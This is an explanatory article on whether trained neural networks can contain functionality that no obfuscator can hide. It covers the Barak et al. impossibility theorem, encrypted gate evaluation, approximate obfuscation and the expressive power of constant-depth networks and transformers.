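# Whether trained neural networks can contain functionality that no obfuscator can hide

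## What does it mean to obfuscate a neural network, and what is known to be impossible?

To obfuscate a computer program is to rewrite it so that it still does its job but its code reveals as little as possible. Programmers have long done this informally to protect licence checks and trade secrets. Cryptographers want a stricter guarantee, that reading the rewritten code is no more useful than running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no method achieves this for every program. A neural network is also a program, and because networks can represent any circuit of bounded size, no method achieves it for every network either. It is an open question whether the proof applies to the networks produced by training.

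A developer may want other people to run a trained model on their own machines without being able to see how it works. The usual ways of distributing a model don't allow both. In October 2026 the French company Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, on its own platform and planned to release the parameters by the end of the month, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. During the preview, users send requests to Mistral's platform and receive answers. After the release, they can run the model on their own machines, but they can also take it apart. A perfect obfuscator would turn the model into a file that anyone could run but that revealed nothing users couldn't learn through the preview.

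These parameters are mostly weights, the numbers that CFG's *Beyond the binary* says define a model's behaviour. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, applies a fixed simple rule (for instance, replacing a negative sum with zero) and passes the number on. Once the architecture (the layout of units and connections) and the weights are fixed, the network is a function, so the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot's answers vary because the software around the network picks words at random, using probabilities the network computes.

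A neural network can have a trillion weights, too many to choose by hand, so a training program sets them. In gradient training, the program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss. It moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction and repeats these steps many times.

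Cryptographers usually state their theorems for Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a string of input bits into a string of output bits. A neural network can be written as a very large Boolean circuit, because a digital computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits and gates can carry out the network's multiplications and additions. Someone who can submit inputs to a circuit and see the outputs, but can't see the gates or the weights, has black-box access to it (also called oracle access). Users of a hosted preview have roughly this access, apart from limits on how often they can submit inputs.

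### Three conditions on an obfuscator

An obfuscator cannot hide what a program reveals in its output. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of a credit card number. If a program prints the number whenever a user enters 0, every working version will print it too. If the number appears only in a comment that has no effect on the output, a good obfuscator should remove it. Most real secrets fall between these cases. They affect the output, but a user might never work them out by running the program. A definition of obfuscation has to specify which of these secrets must be hidden.

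In the full version of the 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) define a circuit obfuscator as an algorithm O, possibly randomized, that turns any circuit C into a new circuit O(C) and meets three conditions.

1. O(C) computes the same function as C, on every input.
2. O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C. Some fixed polynomial p, such as the square or the cube, bounds its size for every C.
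3. O(C) has virtual black-box (VBB) security: whatever an attacker can efficiently compute from O(C), somebody with mere black-box access to C could efficiently compute as well.

The size limit rules out a trivial way to obfuscate a circuit, which is to publish the complete table of its inputs and outputs. That table contains no trace of the original code, but for a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would have 2^784 rows, or about 10^236.

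VBB security has an exact form. Whichever efficient attacker A one picks, some efficient algorithm S, together with some negligible function α, has to satisfy this inequality, whatever circuit C may be:

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Suppose C is a network that screens loan applications, and the attacker wants to know whether it has a backdoor, meaning a secret input pattern that forces an approval. A(O(C)) is the attacker's program A run on the obfuscated network O(C), with full access to its gates. The program outputs a single bit, say 1 for "there is a backdoor" and 0 for "there is none". Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] is the probability that it outputs 1, taken over the random choices of A and O.

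The second probability belongs to S, which cryptographers call the simulator. The superscript C means that S can send inputs to C and receive the outputs, but has no other access to C. The term 1^|C| is a string of ones as long as the description of C. It gives S the size of the circuit and also allows it enough running time, because "efficient" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The outer vertical bars denote the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the attacker's program prints 1 in 97 percent of runs, the simulator must also print 1 in very nearly 97 percent of runs, using only queries, whether or not there is a backdoor.

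On the right-hand side, α(|C|) is the largest gap the definition allows. A function is negligible if it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial. The function 2^−k is negligible, and at k = 128 it is about 3 × 10^−39. The function 1/k^10 is not negligible, because an attacker who repeats the attempt about k^10 times can expect to succeed, and that many repetitions still counts as efficient.

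Barak and colleagues let the attacker print only one bit because this is the weakest requirement they considered for an obfuscator, so proving it impossible also rules out the stronger ones. They considered versions in which the attacker may print anything, but these fail because whoever holds O(C) can always print O(C) itself, which is a working copy of the program, while a user with black-box access often cannot produce one. For a developer, this means that obfuscation would only keep the inside of the file private, and would not stop anyone from copying the file and running the copy.

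### Why the definition needs a family of programs

In the definition, the simulator may depend on the attacker, but the same simulator has to work for every circuit C. If each circuit could have its own simulator, that simulator could contain the circuit, and the definition would not require hiding anything. The same problem arises for any finite list of programs, because a simulator can contain the whole list and use a few queries to identify the program. Barak and colleagues remark that treating program sizes as constants would make obfuscation trivial.

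For this reason, the theory deals with families of programs of ever larger sizes, with a distribution at each size from which somebody draws a program at random. For example, if a program contains a secret key of k bits, honest use becomes only moderately slower as k grows, while guessing the key soon becomes hopeless. The term "negligible" measures this widening gap. Barak and colleagues let the program's size set the level of security, so a developer who wants more security can pad the program with useless gates. Other presentations, such as Block (2026) in *CS 594*, a university lecture course on advanced cryptography, give the obfuscator a separate security parameter alongside the program.

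Under this definition, the question of whether Large 4 can be obfuscated has no answer, because Large 4 is one program of one size. The question makes sense for a recipe that produces networks of every size, with some randomness in the starting weights or the data.

### Functions that queries cannot reveal

Stating what is impossible requires three notions from cryptography and learning theory. The first is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP), but most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

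One can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function is an efficient function with a secret key inside. An observer who can query the function freely but lacks the key cannot efficiently distinguish its answers from random ones, or predict new answers from earlier ones. But the function's code is short and contains the key, so anyone who reads the key there can predict every answer.

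At the other extreme, some classes of functions are exactly learnable with queries, which means that an efficient algorithm with black-box access can write out a program that agrees with the original on every input. A simple example is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant. Querying it with all zeros gives the constant, and then setting one input at a time to 1 gives each weight, so n + 1 queries determine the function completely.

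Barak and colleagues point out that any class of functions that can be learned exactly from queries is trivially obfuscatable. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm and publishes the resulting program. A simulator can do the same, so it ends up with the same program as the attacker. An unobfuscatable family must therefore be hard to learn exactly, but being hard to learn doesn't make a family unobfuscatable. For example, a password check that outputs 1 on one secret string and 0 on everything else is hard to learn from queries, yet Barak and colleagues cite earlier constructions that can be regarded as obfuscators for such functions.

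### The theorem of Barak and colleagues

The theorem from 2001, whose journal version appeared in 2012, runs as follows. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits, each with a secret, such that:

- from any circuit that computes the same function as a member of the family, an efficient algorithm recovers the secret;
- with black-box access to a randomly drawn member, no efficient algorithm can guess even one particular bit of the secret noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

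Such a family is unobfuscatable. The secret was a single bit in the conference paper, but in the full version the attacker recovers the complete original source code, in time roughly quadratic in the running time of the circuit it is given.

The impossibility follows from the phrase "any circuit that computes the same function." An obfuscator's output for any member of the family must be such a circuit, or the obfuscator has violated the first condition. Barak and colleagues show that an obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited computing time, has to hide only one fixed bit from one fixed attacker, and needs to succeed on only a non-negligible fraction of the family. The family is an artificial construction, made of programs that reveal their secret when given their own code in a suitable form.

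For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, the only ones a developer could use, the impossibility result holds even without assuming that one-way functions exist. Such an obfuscator would itself yield a one-way function, because VBB security would make its output hard to trace back to the original program. But the theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, the obfuscator cannot, so assuming that it exists leads to a contradiction.

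Barak and colleagues extend the result to obfuscators that make occasional mistakes, provided that on each input the new circuit is right with high probability over the obfuscator's coin tosses. They leave open whether the result also holds when the new circuit only has to agree with the old one on most inputs from some distribution, such as the uniform one. This open case matters more for neural networks than for most software, because a developer whose model already makes some errors might well accept a few more.

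They also proposed a weaker goal that their theorem doesn't rule out. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) requires only that, if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscations apart. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could achieve this by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Cryptographers spent many years looking for an efficient method, until Jain, Lin and Sahai found one based on assumptions that, Communications of the ACM reported, they consider well-founded. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the field's main pressing question is whether any version of iO can withstand quantum computers, and Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, describe iO as still far from practical.

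### From all networks to trained ones

A theorem of this kind rules out an obfuscator that works for all circuits, but not one that works for a smaller class. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they ask whether obfuscation might work for a restricted class of programs that still contains useful ones. They see little hope in restricting the programs' computing power, because their counterexample needs hardly more than a pseudorandom function does. They think it more promising to restrict the form of the programs or the functions they compute.

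Gradient training may amount to a restriction of that sort. Somebody who sets the weights by hand can make a network compute any circuit that fits into it, including unobfuscatable ones. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps on data such as text and photographs, and it may never reach most of the functions that the architecture could represent. A trained-network class is the distribution of networks that a given architecture, initialisation, training algorithm and data source produce. If some efficient algorithm could learn every network in such a class exactly from queries, obfuscating the class would be trivial. If the class contained an unobfuscatable family, and training reached that family with more than negligible probability, no obfuscator could work for the class. The 2001 theorem doesn't determine whether either condition holds for the networks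 that developers train.

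## Which functionality defeats every obfuscator?

Barak and colleagues build their unobfuscatable family from two short programs, C and D, which share two secret strings, α and β, each consisting of k random bits. C returns β when its input is α, and k zeros on any other input. D takes a program P as input and tests whether P returns β when given α.

- C(x) = β if x = α, and 00…0 otherwise.
- D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

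Suppose a developer obfuscates both programs and gives the results to an attacker. Without understanding the code, the attacker can run the obfuscated checker D on the obfuscated lookup program C and get 1. This works however good the obfuscation is, because the obfuscated C still turns α into β and the obfuscated D still tests whether its input does that.

To show that the checker's answer is informative, Barak and colleagues compare C with a dummy program, Z, which returns k zeros on every input. If the attacker receives Z in place of C, the checker returns 0 (unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k). She can therefore tell from one run whether she has the real lookup program or the dummy.

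### The same task with queries only

For example, if k = 4, α = 1011 and β = 0110, the lookup program returns 0110 on the input 1011 and 0000 on the other fifteen inputs. A user with black-box access can try all sixteen inputs and will find the right one after eight or nine attempts on average, so having the code is hardly an advantage at this size.

At k = 128 there are 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. At a million queries per second, a user can submit 2^40 queries in about 13 days. Each query to the lookup program hits α with probability 2^−128. A query to the checker is no more likely to succeed, because for any program P the user submits, P(α) is a fixed string, and the randomly drawn β equals it with probability 2^−128. Until a guess succeeds, every answer is all zeros, which gives the user no guidance for choosing the next query. The chance of even one success in 2^40 queries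 is at most 2^−88, about 3 × 10^−27, whereas an attacker with the code needs only one run.

This contradicts the VBB condition, which allows only a negligible gap between the probability that the attacker's program prints 1 and the probability that a simulator does. The attacker's program always prints 1 when she has C and almost never does when she has Z. A simulator receives only zeros in both cases, so it must print 1 with almost the same probability in both. The gap is therefore at least about one half in one of the cases.

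The two situations differ because code is a short description of the whole function, and the attacker can use that description as data.

### Joining the programs, and a problem of length

The definition of an obfuscator covers a single program, but the construction so far has two, C and D. Barak and colleagues combine them into one program with an extra input bit, a selector. The combined program runs C on the rest of the input when the selector is 0 and D when it is 1. Black-box access to the combined program is equivalent to black-box access to both C and D. Anyone with its code can fix the selector at 0 to get a lookup program, fix it at 1 to get a checker, and run the checker on the lookup program as before.

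For programs that accept inputs of any length, this nearly completes the proof, which needs no cryptographic assumption. The checker also needs a time limit, since P might run forever. The proof is harder for circuits, because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. Neural networks have the same limitation. A network that takes 784 pixels as input cannot take in a file containing its own million weights.

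With two separate circuits, a designer could give the checker enough input wires to read the obfuscated lookup circuit, because the obfuscator may only enlarge a circuit by a polynomial factor. This fails when the two are joined into one circuit. Fixing the selector of the obfuscated joined circuit produces two circuits of essentially the same size, and a circuit's description is longer than its list of input wires, so the checker always has too few input wires to read the lookup circuit's description. Adding more wires doesn't help, because it also enlarges the joined circuit and therefore the description.

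### Encrypted gate evaluation

Barak and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the attacker run the lookup circuit herself, one gate at a time, on an encrypted copy of α. The checker never has to read the whole circuit. It contains a secret key K and offers three functions:

1. **Encryptions of α.** On input i, the checker returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
2. **The gate function, Hom_K(c, d, op).** The checker takes two encrypted bits c and d and a Boolean operation op. It decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns an encryption of the result.
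3. **The final test.** The checker takes k encrypted bits and decrypts them. If they spell out β, it returns α.

In symbols, the gate function is

Hom_K(c, d, op) = Enc_K(Dec_K(c) op Dec_K(d)).

The name comes from homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on data they cannot read. Four bits specify op, since an operation on two bits has a truth table with four entries. With the encryption scheme below and k = 128, a gate query is 262 bits long and the final test takes 16,512 bits of input. These lengths depend only on k, so the attacker can evaluate a lookup circuit of any size.

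For the encryption, any scheme that meets a certain security condition will do. The standard example uses a pseudorandom function f_K that outputs a single bit:

Enc_K(b) = (r, f_K(r) XOR b).

Here b is the bit to encrypt and r is a fresh random string as long as the key. XOR gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Anyone who has K can compute f_K(r) and apply XOR again to recover b. To everyone else, f_K(r) is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and so is the second part of the ciphertext.

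With the same toy secrets, a circuit for C has to check whether its input is 1011. One of its gates might compute the AND of the third and fourth input bits, which are both 1 in α. Suppose that f_K(0110) = 1, f_K(1101) = 0 and f_K(0011) = 1.

| | What the attacker sees | f_K(r) | The hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third bit of α | (0110, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth bit of α | (1101, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Result of the AND gate | (0011, 0) | 1 | 1 |

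The attacker submits the two ciphertexts (0110, 0) and (1101, 1) together with the truth table of AND. Inside the checker, the gate function decrypts both ciphertexts to 1, computes 1 AND 1 = 1, picks the new string 0011 and returns (0011, 0). The attacker can use this ciphertext as an input to the next gate without knowing whether it encrypts a 0 or a 1.

She works through the rest of the lookup circuit the same way and gets four ciphertexts that contain 0, 1, 1 and 0. The final test matches these bits to β and returns 1011. If she had received the dummy program Z, all four ciphertexts would have contained 0, and the test would have revealed nothing.

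### Why the gate function is no help without the code

A user with black-box access can call the same three functions and run circuits of their own design on the encrypted α. But they lack the circuit they need, one that turns α into β. They can query the lookup program only on inputs they can write out in full, and they have α only in encrypted form. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) gives the same explanation for the difference, that a simulator cannot break the function into single gates and so has nothing to evaluate under encryption.

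The gate function decrypts whatever a user submits, but Barak and colleagues show that it doesn't leak α if the encryption scheme is secure against a fairly strong attack. In this attack, the adversary can have any ciphertexts she likes decrypted until she receives the one she has to break, and after that she can still request encryptions. The scheme above is secure against this attack if f_K is pseudorandom.

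Their argument replaces the answers of the gate function with encryptions of 0, one answer at a time, starting from the last. Suppose that one of these replacements noticeably changed what the user does. Then somebody could use that user to break the encryption scheme:

- They would answer the user's earlier gate queries by decrypting the submitted bits.
- They would insert the ciphertext they want to break as the answer in question.
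- They would answer every later query with an encryption of 0, which requires no decryption.

Since the scheme is secure, no replacement makes a noticeable difference. After all the replacements, the gate function returns only encryptions of 0, which the user does not need, and the only remaining information about α is its encrypted bits.

Circuits are deterministic, but encryption needs a fresh random string r each time. The checker therefore computes r from the query, using another pseudorandom function with its own key K′. Repeating a query gives the same ciphertext, and different queries give strings that look unrelated. The strings must be long because a user can request an encryption of a known bit, by choosing an operation that always outputs 1, and so learn f_K(r) for that r. With four-bit strings, the user would soon have the complete table of f_K. With 128-bit strings, the chance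 that any two of 2^40 ciphertexts share the same r is about 2^−49.

### Recovering the whole source code

So far, the attacker can tell whether a circuit contains C or Z, which is already enough to defeat every circuit obfuscator. To let the attacker recover the complete program, Barak and colleagues add one more lookup program. On the input α, it returns the full description of the checker D, including its keys, and another random string, γ. On every other input, it returns zeros. Each member of the final family is a single circuit that uses a selector to combine C, D and this additional program.

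Suppose an attacker has any circuit that computes the same function, no matter who rewrote it or how. She proceeds as follows.

1. She fixes the selector in each of its positions and gets three circuits: C₁, which acts like C, D₁, which acts like D, and E₁, which acts like the additional lookup program.
2. She asks D₁ for encryptions of the k bits of α.
3. She goes through C₁ gate by gate and sends each gate to the gate function of D₁.
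4. She submits the encrypted outputs to the final test in D₁ and receives α.
5. She runs C₁ on α to get β, and E₁ on α to get the description of D and the string γ.
6. She writes down the original circuit, since α, β, D and γ determine it completely.

If C₁ has s gates, the attack takes k + s + 1 queries to D₁. Each query runs a circuit of roughly the same size as C₁, so the running time is roughly quadratic in s. For a circuit with a million gates, the attack needs about 10^12 gate operations, which one computer can easily perform. Someone with only black-box access still cannot distinguish γ from any other random string.

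The attacker examines only the gates of C₁. She just runs D₁ and E₁, so an obfuscator that made them completely unreadable would not stop her. Disguising C₁ with useless gates would not help either, because the attack evaluates those gates too and gets the same output bits.

She does need a complete description of C₁. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015) note in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* that VBB obfuscation becomes possible in some models where programs have no such description. One example is a program that performs part of its computation inside secure hardware that nobody can open. A file that a user can copy and run on any machine lacks this protection.

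Barak and colleagues also add their construction to a useful program, a secure digital signature program with signing key SK. They attach a member F of their family, so that to sign a message m, the new program outputs the ordinary signature, the value F(m), and SK combined with γ by XOR. People who see only signatures cannot distinguish γ from random bits, so the masked key is useless to them. Anyone with code for the signing program can extract F, compute γ and recover SK. The new scheme is as secure as the old one while the owner keeps the program private, but no obfuscator can make the program safe to publish.

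Another variant replaces the zeros that the lookup programs return on most inputs with the outputs of a pseudorandom function, which makes the whole program a pseudorandom function. A user with black-box access would see random-looking bits on every input and could not tell that the program contains anything unusual.

### Three ingredients to look for

To find out whether a trained network belongs to a family like this one, one can look for the parts on which the attack depends:

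- **A stored secret.** The program maps a hidden input α to a hidden output β, and α is too long for anyone to find by trying inputs.
- **A checker that can run a supplied computation.** The program accepts a computation from outside, applies it to α while α stays hidden, and tests whether the result is β.
- **Keyed encryption that resists queries.** The program encrypts and decrypts with a secret key, and users cannot break the encryption even though they can submit ciphertexts of their own.

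The checker must also use the same α and β as the stored secret, and all three of its functions must use the same key. A program with a password check, an unrelated interpreter and an unrelated cipher would have all three abilities, but this attack would fail against it. The gate function must work reliably many times in a row, because the output of each gate becomes the input of another.

These ingredients are sufficient, but later work shows that not all of them are necessary. Cryptographers now have fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone with a public key compute on encrypted data without the owner's help. Alagic and colleagues use it to remove the gate function from the program, so the attacker does the encrypted computation on her own machine. Their program stores the secret and otherwise outputs only fixed strings: the encrypted α, the public key in small blocks, and an obfuscated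 version of the final test. Obfuscators for this narrow kind of test exist, under a suitable assumption.

This version requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Alagic and colleagues assume that learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, is hard even for quantum computers. This assumption lets them also rule out obfuscators that turn an ordinary circuit into a quantum state. Their result implies that a trained network doesn't strictly need to be able to process encrypted gates to defeat every obfuscator. Memorising the right strings could be enough, although the network would still have to get those strings from somewhere.

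Bitansky and Paneth's *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (2012) gives a different family of unobfuscatable programs. Each program contains a secret bit and a secret string x, and publishes y = g(x), where g is a one-way function. It then acts as the verifier in an interactive proof, and releases the secret bit if it accepts a user's proof that y is an output of g. A user who can only exchange messages with the verifier must know a string that g maps to y to get a proof accepted, even if they can restart the conversation as often as they like. But the proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This is shown by giving an algorithm that uses the verifier's code to produce a conversation the verifier accepts, without knowing such a string. Anyone with the code can run that algorithm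 and get the bit. So a network could be impossible to obfuscate even if it lacks the checker used by Barak and colleagues.

### Whether an approximate copy escapes

The attack assumes that the obfuscated circuit agrees with the original on every input, and even one wrong answer could make the attack fail. As Bitansky and Paneth explain, the attacker queries the obfuscated circuit on inputs derived from its own code, so the errors could fall on exactly those inputs.

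An obfuscator could exploit this by picking one of exponentially many circuits for the lookup program, working out which gate queries the attack would make when it reads that circuit, and building in a wrong answer to one of them. Because the error's location would depend on the choice of circuit, the copy would almost always be right on any particular input, yet the attack would fail every time.

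Barak and colleagues close this loophole by changing the gate function so that each query includes an additional string, which the attacker picks at random. The checker uses a pseudorandom function to compute the randomness for its encryption from the whole query. If the rest of the query stays the same, each additional string gives a different value, and every possible value occurs once. A randomly chosen string therefore produces a fresh random encryption of the result. The attacker cannot predict which encryption she will get, so she can't use this freedom to break the scheme.

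With this change, the structure of the copy affects a gate query only through the two hidden bits and the operation, which have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible combinations. If the copy is wrong with probability at most ε on each input, over the random choices of the obfuscator, then each gate query goes wrong with probability at most 64ε. For a lookup circuit with a million gates and ε = 10^−9, the gate queries make the attack fail with probability at most 6.4 percent. In general, the attacker recovers the source code with probability at least 1 − ε · p(k), where p is a fixed polynomial.

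This guarantee is useful only if the error rate is low enough for the size of the circuit. With a million gates and an error rate of 1 percent on each input, the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also requires the copy to be reliable on every input, including ones no ordinary user would submit.

Barak and colleagues insisted on this because agreement on almost all inputs doesn't guarantee a working copy. A program that verifies digital signatures rejects almost every string, so a program that rejects everything agrees with it on almost all inputs but never accepts a valid signature. A looser standard would also defeat their own attack. At k = 128, the dummy program Z agrees with C on all but one of 2^128 inputs. A copy with dummies in place of both lookup programs would therefore be nearly perfect by this measure, yet contain no gates that turn α into β. They left open whether obfuscation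 is possible under this looser standard.

Bitansky and Paneth answered this question for uniformly random inputs in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (2012). They construct what they call robust unobfuscatable functions, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist. A trapdoor permutation rearranges a set of strings in a way that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. The RSA function is the best-known candidate. This assumption is standard, though stronger than the existence of one-way functions.

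In the abstract reproduced in *Two papers on Obfuscation, Non-Black-Box Simulation, and Resettable Cryptography*, Bitansky and Paneth require agreement on only slightly more than half of uniformly random inputs. The threshold could hardly be lower. A program that follows one function on inputs that begin with 0 and a different function on inputs that begin with 1 agrees with each on at least half of all inputs, so nobody could say which of the two it copies.

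In the formal version by Canetti and colleagues, an attacker can recover the entire secret key from any code that agrees with the function on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the inputs, for every ε that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial. The attack also works against an obfuscator whose copies are accurate only on average. If the copies agree with the original on 60 percent of inputs on average, then at least one copy in twenty agrees on 55 percent or more, and the attacker recovers the key from each of these. VBB security would require the attacker's probability of success to be negligible.

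Unlike the lookup program of 2001, a function with this property cannot keep its secret key on a single input, because a copy could leave that input out. Its behaviour on any set of slightly more than half of the inputs must contain enough information to reconstruct the key.

Bitansky and Paneth also consider an obfuscated copy that may decline to answer but never gives a wrong answer. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, they show that there is no general method for obfuscating programs this way, even if the copy may decline on almost every input.

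Canetti and colleagues used the result on approximate copies to show that a random oracle does not get around the impossibility either. A random oracle is a public function with completely random outputs that everyone can query but that has no short description. Suppose an obfuscator and the programs it produces can both consult one. Canetti and colleagues run the obfuscated program on many random inputs, record the oracle's answers, and package them with the program, so that it no longer needs the oracle. The packaged program makes mistakes when it needs an important answer that never came up during the test runs, but enough test runs make this as rare as they like. This gives an approximate obfuscator that works without an oracle, which Bitansky and Paneth's theorem rules out for the functions in that theorem.

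Tolerating errors on random inputs therefore doesn't help a general-purpose obfuscator. A particular program may still be easier to protect approximately than exactly, as the dummy copies of the 2001 family suggest. The choice of input distribution also matters, especially for neural networks. Developers judge an image classifier by its performance on photographs, which are a tiny share of all possible pixel arrangements. A copy could agree with the original on every photograph but disagree on most uniformly random inputs, and Bitansky and Paneth's theorem doesn't apply to such a copy.

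## Can a neural network compute that functionality?

A neural network can compute every program in the family of Barak and colleagues, because its units can act as logic gates. A unit that replaces a negative sum with zero computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the usual gates are:

- AND: ReLU(x + y − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- XOR: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
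- NOT: 1 − x

With only four possible inputs, it is easy to check the two-input gates completely.

| x | y | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Shamir gives the XOR formula in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk about joint work with three other cryptographers. XOR takes two units, while AND and OR take one each. NOT takes none, because the designer can make the next layer use 1 − x instead of x by flipping the sign of a weight and adjusting a constant.

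To translate a whole circuit, the designer puts each gate in a later layer than the gates that supply its inputs. If a gate uses a value from several layers back, relay units in the layers in between pass it on unchanged, since ReLU(x) = x when x is 0 or 1. A circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth d (the number of gates on its longest path) becomes a network with d hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). The network needs at most 2s units for the gates and at most (n + s)d relays, so its size stays polynomial.

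An obfuscator for all neural networks would therefore give an obfuscator for all circuits. To obfuscate a circuit, one could translate it into a network, obfuscate the network, and translate the result back into a circuit. The 2001 theorem shows that no obfuscator works for all circuits, so none works for all networks, provided that users can submit only zeros and ones.

### Networks with a constant number of layers

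A developer might hope to avoid the theorem by using only shallow networks, which threshold circuits model well. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum z of its inputs reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. If z and t are whole numbers, two ReLU units can compute the same output, because ReLU(z − t + 1) − ReLU(z − t) is 0 when z is below t and 1 otherwise. TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits can compute with polynomial size and constant depth. Constant depth means that the number of layers stays the same, at twenty for example, whether the input has a hundred bits or a million.

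Barak and colleagues prove that TC0 contains an unobfuscatable family if factoring Blum integers is hard. A Blum integer is a product of two primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 77 = 7 × 11.

Constant depth is enough, even though the attacker has to evaluate an entire lookup circuit on encrypted bits, because she does this through a long series of queries. On each query, the checker runs only one of its three functions, and each function can decrypt all the bits it receives in parallel. The lookup programs only compare their input with α. So the whole program is shallow if the pseudorandom function inside the encryption scheme is shallow.

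Naor and Reingold had already built such functions. One version, which rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption instead of factoring, has a short formula. The key consists of exponents a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, and the function multiplies a₀ by each aᵢ for which the input bit xᵢ is 1. It then raises a fixed number g to that product, modulo a prime p.

A toy example uses p = 23, g = 2 and the exponents 3, 5 and 7. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. On the input 10, the exponent is 3 × 5 = 15, which reduces to 4, and the output is 2⁴ = 16. On the input 11, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which reduces to 6, and the output is 64 modulo 23, or 18. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell such outputs from random members of the group.

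Both steps amount to multiplying a list of numbers, because g raised to any power is a product of some of the stored values g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply such a list. The version based on factoring works similarly, modulo a Blum integer.

Limiting the number of layers therefore doesn't make obfuscation possible if the limit is a large enough constant and the layers can be wide. A stricter limit might exclude the family, but Barak and colleagues note that it would also exclude many useful cryptographic programs.

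### What is known about transformers

Most language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

Researchers had earlier shown that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute anything outside TC0, but the result leaves open whether it can compute everything inside TC0, including the unobfuscatable family.

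Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, supplied the missing direction for transformers that receive extra blank tokens after the input. If the number of blanks can grow polynomially with the input length, these transformers compute exactly the problems in TC0. (More precisely, they match the uniform version of TC0, in which one simple procedure describes the circuits for all input lengths.)

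Every problem in this class can be written as a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. For an input of n tokens and a formula with k variables, their construction adds about n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at all the blanks at once. To check whether a statement holds for a majority of positions, attention averages its truth values over the relevant blanks, and the network compares the average with one half. With 100 input tokens and three variables, this takes about a million blanks, so the construction proves what transformers can express but would be a wasteful way to build one.

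Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention that draws only on the highest-scoring positions. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extended the result to the softmax attention used in practical models, which gives every position some weight. They also found that wider vectors at each position add no expressive power once the precision is logarithmic.

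Precision matters because padded transformers can compute only AC0 if the number of bits in each number stays constant as the input grows. AC0 is the class of constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. These circuits cannot decide whether most of their input bits are ones, so the theorem about TC0 does not apply to them. The distinction matters little for a single model, because the logarithm of the input length grows so slowly that numbering a million positions takes only 20 bits.

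Together, these results mean that someone could build a transformer by hand for each member of the unobfuscatable family in TC0. The builder could put the secret keys in a fixed hidden prefix that the transformer reads before the user's input. Since the results concern yes-or-no answers, the user would request the output one bit at a time.

Language models can also generate intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. Each new token depends on the tokens already generated, so a calculation can pass through the model's layers many times. Merrill and Sabharwal cite earlier work showing that this allows transformers to solve sequential problems outside TC0, under standard conjectures, though generating tokens one at a time is slow. Repeating a block of layers also adds computational power. Svete and colleagues show that if the number of repetitions grows as a power of the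 logarithm of the input length, padded transformers match threshold circuits of the corresponding depth.

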